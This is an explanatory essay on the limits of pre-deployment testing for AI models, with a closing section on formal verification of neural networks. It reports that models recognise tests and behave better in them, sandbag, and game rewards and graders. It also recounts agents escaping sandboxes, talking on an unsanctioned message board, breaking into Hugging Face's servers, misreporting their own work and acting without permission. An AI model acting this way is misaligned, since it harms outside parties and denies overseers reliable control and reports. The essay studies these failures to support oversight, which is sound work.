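Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a project that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so the figures measure the ability to recognise tests, not how often the models think about testing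 unprompted or act on it. The figures' accuracy also depends on the models having answered honestly, and the public transcripts of real use may differ from any one company's traffic.

Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, also contain evidence that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports significant rates of this evaluation awareness and notes that the model does not always say when it has it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's activations showed signs that it was considering whether it was being tested.

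*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

Other studies found smaller effects on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that found a limited effect when models mention being tested, and another in which compliance differed by more than 1% between conditions in only five of 25 models. These results fit with the OpenAI study if recognising a test and acting on it are separate tendencies that vary between models. After experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

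### From "passed" to "safe"

The effect on confidence can be large even if a model misses some of the cues. In the earlier good-or-bad example, 3,000 clean tests reduced the chance that a model was bad, with a failure rate of one in 1,000, from 50% to 4.7%. Now suppose the bad model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does. It then fails only once in 10,000 tests and gets through all 3,000 with probability 0.74. The remaining chance that the model is bad is

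(0.5 × 0.741) / (0.5 × 0.741 + 0.5 × 0.997) = 43%

If the bad model recognises every test, the figure stays at about 50% however many tests the assessor runs. If it recognises 90% of them, she could compensate by running ten times as many, but only if she knew the recognition rate. She cannot learn that rate by counting passes, because a good model and a bad one that recognises the tests produce the same results.

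The earlier limit for inputs missing from a test has a more general form, which needs no assumption about how the model reacts. Let *d* be the largest difference between how often anything can happen in test inputs and how often it can happen in real ones. After *n* clean tests, the installer can claim only that the failure rate in use satisfies

p ≤ d + 3/n

No method of telling tests from real use can achieve an AUC higher than 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so an AUC of 0.89 means that d is at least 0.53. For tests as recognisable as those in EvalDetectBench, a perfect record would not by itself rule out misbehaviour in about half of real conversations. This is the worst case, and the studies give no evidence that current models come close to it. But an installer who wants to claim more needs a reason, beyond the pass mark, to believe that the model doesn't act on the difference between tests and real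 use.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a further weakness. A model passes them by scoring low, so deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would look the same as a lack of ability. In *AI Sandbagging*, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when instructed, underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on harmless ones. This does not show that the models do so without instruction. Still, any argument that a model is safe because it is incapable has to account for possible sandbagging. That includes Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outside reviewers examined in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

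### How far realistic tests help

More realistic tests make d smaller. In the hospital's silent trial, the third premise already holds for ordinary images, because the classifier receives the same images it would receive in use. A deliberate trigger is still possible, because a saboteur can wait until after the trial to use it.

Developers of chatbots can do something similar by taking real conversations and having a new model write the next reply, which is closer to real use than an invented scenario. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. The models' judgements of whether a transcript was a test still depended on which company's model had written the original conversation. They therefore recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the new one.

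Anthropic filtered its test scenarios for realism when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then showed evaluation awareness less often, and its measured misbehaviour rose slightly, as one would expect if the less realistic scenarios had made the model look better than it was.

Matching a test to real use is harder for models that act on computers. Testers can't use a replayed conversation to see what happens after a new action, because the real system never responded to it. They can build a simulated system, which may contain cues that the model is being tested, or connect the model to a real system and risk real harm. The long-running OpenAI model described earlier showed its unwanted persistence only when the company took this risk in limited, monitored use.

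### What access to development adds

A reviewer with access to development can look for evidence that the model's answers don't contain. For example, the reviewer can test intermediate models to see when a behaviour appeared. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A buyer who tests only the final model sees the 80% but cannot tell that training increased it.

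Reviewers can test how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such experiment. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, Claude Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from its operator and to help with misuse, while other results changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be less safe in realistic conditions than its test results suggest, or considering whether it is being tested may be one way it spots misuse, which would also protect it in real conversations.

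In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared auditors with different levels of access. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. First they taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that this training had not covered.

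Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the training data, analysing activations and probing the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed.

This is the most direct evidence that development-stage access helps people find what behavioural tests miss, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also included documents describing the supposed flaws, which gave the other teams something to search for. An objective that arose without such documents would be harder to find.

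In theory, a dishonest developer can also plant a white-box undetectable backdoor, which stays hidden even from a reviewer who has the weights and training data, because the developer changes only the random numbers used in training. The 2022 paper suggests that the client could supply those numbers or require proof that they were truly random, together with proof that the agreed training algorithm ran correctly. Producing these proofs takes considerably more computation than training, and the approach works only when the client can specify the whole algorithm in advance.

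## Harm that occurs before deployment testing

A test at the end of development can prevent only harm that comes after it. The fourth premise of the argument for substitution is therefore that no serious harm comes earlier, and that people can still act on a failure when they find it. This premise nearly always holds for the X-ray classifier. For a language model, whether it holds depends on what the model can do during training and testing.

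### Labels and actions

During training, the classifier only produces scores that a program compares with the radiologists' labels. If it misses a collapsed lung, no doctor acts on the answer, so no patient suffers. The company could develop a terrible classifier, discover this in the last test, and lose only time and money.

Developers train many language models to work as agents, which complete tasks by running programs and using other software. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's commands really run during each attempt, so developers put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else. If the sandbox fails, a harmful command does the same damage in training as after release.

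Testing for rare failures can itself cause harm. A model that fails at exactly the rate *p* has a 95% chance of failing at least once during the 3/*p* runs that testers need to rule that rate out. With the classifier, such a failure is a wrong number in a file, but if the failure is an attack on somebody's servers, the test has a 95% chance of causing at least one attack unless the sandbox contains it. Testers therefore need good evidence that the sandbox works before they start, because evidence from the test would come too late.

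### Three routes to early harm

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release suits cars, toys and medical devices because their main risk is to the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even before its developer releases it.

A model can cause harm during training or testing if it pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Harm can also come from internal use, because employees could misuse a model the public does not know about, or the model could exceed its instructions while it has access to the company's code and computers. For example, OpenAI's long-running model published results on a public site while only the company was using it.

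The remaining route to harm is theft of the weights. A thief gets the model without the filters and monitoring the developer adds for release, and a later release test has no effect on the stolen copy. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than deployment. A company can withdraw a public model or tell its staff to stop using one, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

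METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary. It wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to protect the weights before building more powerful models. Its post gave no example of a model that had caused harm before deployment testing, so in early 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have called the danger speculative.

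OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses some of the harm that a model could cause before deployment testing. It rates a model's dangerous ability as High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and as Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. At the High level, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and safeguards in place before release. For models that reach this level in hacking, the framework also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use, partly because such a model might get around its sandbox or monitoring.

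At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". If a model reaches that level in hacking ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI has to test a model to find out which level it has reached, so a test of hacking ability may be the first sign that the model needed stronger safeguards. The framework also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a wide range of lesser harm falls below its thresholds.

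### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report explain how this happened.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it to decide which safeguards its models would need on release, and switched some safeguards off so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but the sandboxes could reach an internal OpenAI service that the agents used to install software.

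Problems with this service had started during training, two months earlier. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software service. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet.

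OpenAI's staff saw several warnings. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The software service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI removed the access that agents had gained, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not understood that there was a message board or why it mattered. By the next day, the agents had built a new board and found another way onto the internet.

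Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents looked for answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 10 and 13 July, they used publicly exposed login details and previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and download private code, though some agents refused to take part.

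Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in had no effect on their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on its own network three days later, and its investigators linked that activity to the attack on 20 July.

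### Which checks were due

No release test could have prevented the break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, played a smaller part. OpenAI had not applied its public products' safeguards to all internal tests. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate of attempts to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

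Evidence from training might have prevented the incident. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. A reviewer who saw these trends in June would have had good reason to delay a hacking test, or at least watch it closely.

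OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the July incident, so the claim is better evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of that incident than that they would catch an unfamiliar problem.

The missed warnings show that access to development evidence does not help unless somebody understands it and can stop the work. Most of the information about them comes from OpenAI itself. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether OpenAI has listed all the signs its staff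 missed in May and June.

### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI then moved much more of its checking into training. On 18 August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. The company said it would now require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", where aligned means acting as intended and accepting human oversight.

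Monitoring became compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level, so the framework's requirement for safeguards during development now applied to a real model. By then OpenAI had put new security requirements in place and had restarted the large run on 28 August.

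These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that the model had contacted an outside chatbot and that, by OpenAI's account, a monitor caught it. If so, the new monitoring worked even though the sandbox had failed again.

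Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines ask developers to:

- review the training data and penalise models that exploit their training environments;
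- track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which work must stop;
- attack the sandbox with intermediate versions of the model, to find weaknesses before the finished model does;
- keep records of the agents' work that nobody can alter afterwards.

thezvi adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist are among those who would have to approve a run. He doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and what such a case must contain remains in dispute. But a requirement to make the argument before training continues already gives up the idea that a test of the finished model is enough.

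The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and now keeps frontier models in training off the live internet. Once employees start using a model, it may reach the wider internet and the company's messages, code and internal systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring at this stage.

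Starting to use a model internally is a kind of deployment. A model that behaves well in a sealed sandbox may behave differently with access to a company's code, just as a classifier that works on one hospital's images may perform worse at another. If the model is first tested under realistic conditions just before public release, employees will already have used it under those conditions before it was tested under them.

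OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that can halt a research task's output within 35 seconds. The Insider reports that any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. The model's software must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down. This was already in force for frontier research in November, while OpenAI was still extending it to other work.

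Outsiders have begun to examine these arrangements. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says Apollo will assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. He welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

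### Anthropic's outside tests

Anthropic had a similar problem with tests that other organisations ran. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during these tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but somebody had left it open by mistake, so they did not have to break out of anything to reach those systems.

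Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in environments it considered higher-risk. On 19 August, before Anthropic published this account, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but its later post suggests that the claim overstated the difference between the two companies.

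The company now asks outside testers to check the sandbox before each evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out of it under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should make sure that each task can be solved, since an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way around it. These checks resemble the laboratory and animal studies that come before a drug trial. An installer can carry them out without knowing how the developer trained the model, but only by starting with tests in which the model can do little harm.

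### A release that late testing stopped

The best evidence for relying on testing at deployment comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the new model's release in late September 2026 because of problems found in internal tests. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

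Here the test did what supporters of late testing would want. It revealed serious faults in the finished model, and OpenAI gave up a release to keep them from reaching the public. The published account mentions no harm that the model did before the test, so as far as outsiders can tell, the fourth premise held.

However, GPT-6.1 Astra failed testing because its faults appeared there, so its withdrawal gives little reassurance that testing would catch a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. OpenAI also said that Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused after the September escape. Late testing stopped Astra's release that same month, but by then another model had already reached the internet from inside a training run.

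### What a late failure costs

OpenAI lost a release, but it hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model, the version that exists before that training. Finding a fault earlier can save even more work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before this behaviour, and changed the environments that had caused the behaviour.

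Monitoring for such faults costs money too. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If that activity made up the whole cost of a training run, monitoring would add at most a fifth to the cost. Monitoring that catches faults near the start would then save money if it prevented more than one run in five from failing at the end, even without counting the harm avoided. Model activity is actually only part of the cost, so fewer saved runs would be enough.

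Retraining fixes a fault only if it changes the fault's cause. Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. The resulting model tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

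The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that flawed training environments can cause dangerous behaviour. It does not show that they caused the real incidents, because Anthropic had deliberately collected bad environments and says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. But a developer who rejects a model after the final test and trains another in the same environments has little reason to expect the new model to be better.

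If developers train a model to pass a test it failed, its results can improve partly because it recognises that it is being tested, as OpenAI's earlier work on covert actions showed. The final test also cannot show in which environments a model learned to deceive, but records and intermediate versions of the model can narrow this down, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview.

Even a successful repair may not last. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests simulating the original conditions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A few weeks later, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. These tests were different, so the new model may still have resisted that temptation, but better behaviour in one version does not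 guarantee it in the next. Littlewood's rule of treating each repaired program as new is sensible here too.

Checks on training environments can also fail. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

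## What mathematical verification of a trained network proves

In formal verification, engineers treat a trained network as a mathematical function and try to prove that its outputs are acceptable for every input in a chosen set. This suits requirements such as the earlier one that no brightness change of up to 2% switches the output from "collapsed" to "clear".

### Why tests cannot cover a region

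Brightness can vary continuously, so between any two levels that a tester tries there are infinitely many that she hasn't tried. A network can go wrong on a tiny part of that range. Many neurons in image classifiers apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Three of them are enough to produce a spike:

s(x) = [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)] / w

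This function is zero everywhere except for a spike between a and a + 2w, which reaches 1 in the middle. If w is one millionth, 1,000 evenly spaced tests between 0 and 1 have about a 0.2% chance of hitting the spike. No matter how close together the tests are, a narrower spike can fit between them.

Stored images have a limited number of brightness levels, but even an eight-by-eight image has far too many possible versions to test, as the earlier example showed.

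A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, needs the requirement as a formula. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an X-ray x, and let t be the score at which the software flags a collapsed lung. If the classifier flags x, it is robust around x when

f(x′) ≥ t for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.02 covers any pattern of pixel changes of up to 2% of that range, including a uniform change in brightness. The verifier tries to prove the property by showing that no image x′ within these limits can score below t. Any such image is a counterexample that disproves the property.

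### Bounds worked out by hand

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. All these values are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The output y is therefore at least 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.1 and at most 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.9. This simple arithmetic proves that y is above 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

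The true range is narrower. Since both neurons pass their inputs on unchanged, y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7. So y always stays above 0.2, but the interval method cannot prove it. The method combines the lowest values of h₁ and h₂, which cannot occur together because h₁ is lowest when x₂ is 0.3 and h₂ is lowest when x₂ is 0.1. Errors of this kind only widen the bounds, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim but cannot prove a false one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods based on such approximations can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

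One remedy is to keep track of where each value came from. Write x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then

h₁ = 0.3 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

h₂ = 0.7 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂

y = 0.5 + 0.2e₁

The e₂ terms cancel, which leaves the exact range of 0.3 to 0.7. A set of values described by formulas that share terms in this way is called a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends zonotopes as a good compromise between speed and detail. However, the verifier has to approximate again if a neuron's input could be either positive or negative.

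Another remedy is to cut the region into pieces. If each piece covers a width w of x₂'s range, the interval method shows that y is at least 0.3 − w. For the whole range, w is 0.2 and the bound is 0.1. Cutting the range into halves raises the bound to exactly 0.2, which is just too low, and cutting it into quarters raises it to 0.25, which completes the proof. Splitting works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph makes 2³⁰⁷².

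### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Exact solvers can instead split the problem by neuron. Suppose x₂ can now reach 0.5, so that x₁ − x₂ may be negative. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then y = 2x₁ − 0.5 as before, which is at least 0.3. If x₂ is larger, h₁ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is more than 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. So y is always at least 0.3, but intervals show only that y is not negative. The network is linear within each case, so standard software can solve each one exactly, but *k* neurons whose inputs can be either positive or negative can produce 2ᵏ cases.

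*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of the same name that avoids many case splits. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies as it goes, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. Its developers tested it on the prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it handled networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

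ACAS Xu has 45 networks with 300 neurons each, so the worst case for each network is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs determine which turn the system advises. A requirement can therefore state ranges for the inputs and restrict the advice within them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

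The most successful tools now use branch and bound. They search for a counterexample and calculate quick bounds for the whole region. If neither settles the question, they split an input's range or a neuron's two cases and repeat the process on each part, often handling many parts at once on a graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The main track had 24 sets of questions, up from 16 in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

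The winner's results on five of those sets show how much difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Disproved | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
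| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG16, was easier for the tool to verify than vision transformers a thousandth of its size. Vision transformers process images with the same basic design as a language model, and their calculations are harder to bound. Some of the VGG16 questions also allowed only one pixel to change. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove.

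A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues penalised the fourth-placed tool 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof is harder to check. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. These results may be correct, but the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the test was unlikely to reveal false proofs. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

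### A certificate from random noise

For networks that are too large for these tools, randomized smoothing offers a statistical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives that answer with a probability *p* above one half, then no alteration smaller than

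R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction *p* of the curve below it. The guarantee holds because a small alteration barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the answer must keep its majority until the alteration reaches R.

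Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier answers "collapsed" for all 3,000 noisy copies of an X-ray. By the 3/n rule, *p* is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, so R is 0.77. A single pixel could change by most of the range from black to white without changing the result. But if all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image change equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.77 / 224 = 0.0034 in each, or about 0.3%, far less than the 2% in the brightness requirement.

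Running a thousand times as many copies would raise R only to 1.19. More noise would raise R faster, but would also hide details the classifier needs, so developers usually have to train the network on noisy images. The hospital would have to use the smoothed classifier for its patients, because the certificate doesn't apply to the original one. Each X-ray would need thousands of runs instead of one. In return, the hospital can produce the certificate without seeing the weights, however large the network is.

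### Requirements that have no formula

A verifier can prove that a classifier is robust, meaning that it treats similar images alike, but this does not prove that the classifier is accurate. A classifier that answers "clear" for every X-ray is perfectly robust, because no change to an image alters its answer. The hospital still needs radiologists to say which answers are right.

ACAS Xu avoids much of this problem because its inputs describe the state of the aircraft directly. A car that must brake for pedestrians receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that defines a pedestrian in pixels, just as nobody has one for a collapsed lung. Engineers can still write "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" in temporal logic, a formal language for how a system must behave over time, using a symbol such as pedestrian(x) for the condition. Bensalem and colleagues object that this symbol refers to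 what is actually in the scene and does not cover the ways the network that detects pedestrians can fail.

Researchers have partly worked around this problem by using other learned models to turn a requirement into numbers. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerned the requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is not human when asked. The designers collected sentences that people might use to ask this, rewrote each in several ways, and used a language model to turn every version into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box around each group of points and asked whether a small classifier would recognise every point in the box as this kind of question. The sentence classifiers in the table come from this work and from a similar set of medical questions. The tool disproved 61% of the properties, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist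 such failures.

The box only approximates the requirement. It may contain points that match no real sentence, so a counterexample might not be something a user could type. A new way of asking the question may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Another benchmark, which uses a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, has the same limitation. Several tools proved 64 of its 72 properties, but the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the network can produce.

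Bensalem and colleagues prefer to give up certainty and aim for a statistical guarantee. Their proposal has two steps. Engineers analyse and test the whole system, partly in simulation, and then analyse the learned component in detail. For a requirement φ, they want to show that

P(err(φ) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where err(φ) is the error in estimating whether the system meets φ, and ε and δ are small numbers. They doubt that a network can achieve this alone, so they add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the network in use. The monitor groups the network's past decisions by similarity and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new decision that falls in a box of good ones and rejects a decision that falls in a box of bad ones.

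The number of known cases in a box limits what engineers can claim about it. By Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools the paper suggests, they need

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

cases to show that the true error rate in the box exceeds the observed one by no more than ε. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 600. Engineers must also estimate how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes, and the paper leaves the calculation that would combine the two estimates to future work. The proposal replaces the missing formula with labelled examples, which makes it usable for pedestrians and X-rays. But it then depends on sampling, so it cannot escape the huge numbers of cases needed to rule out very rare failures.

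### Large models and small regions

Language models are hard to verify partly because they accept so many inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten words or fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs may, in the worst case, have to try about as many inputs as exist. It argues that a practical proof needs a set of texts with a structure that rules can describe, so that the verifier can reason about many texts at once.

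The chatbot benchmark paper suggests verifying a small network that screens inputs for a larger one. This is a sensible use of current methods, because they can verify a network that small. But the proof covers only the screening, so the large model could still mishandle a text that the small one correctly lets through.

Proofs about images usually cover very small regions. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. In 93 of 100 cases, the leading tools proved that the networks still recognised the object, but a robot's camera will move much further in ordinary use.

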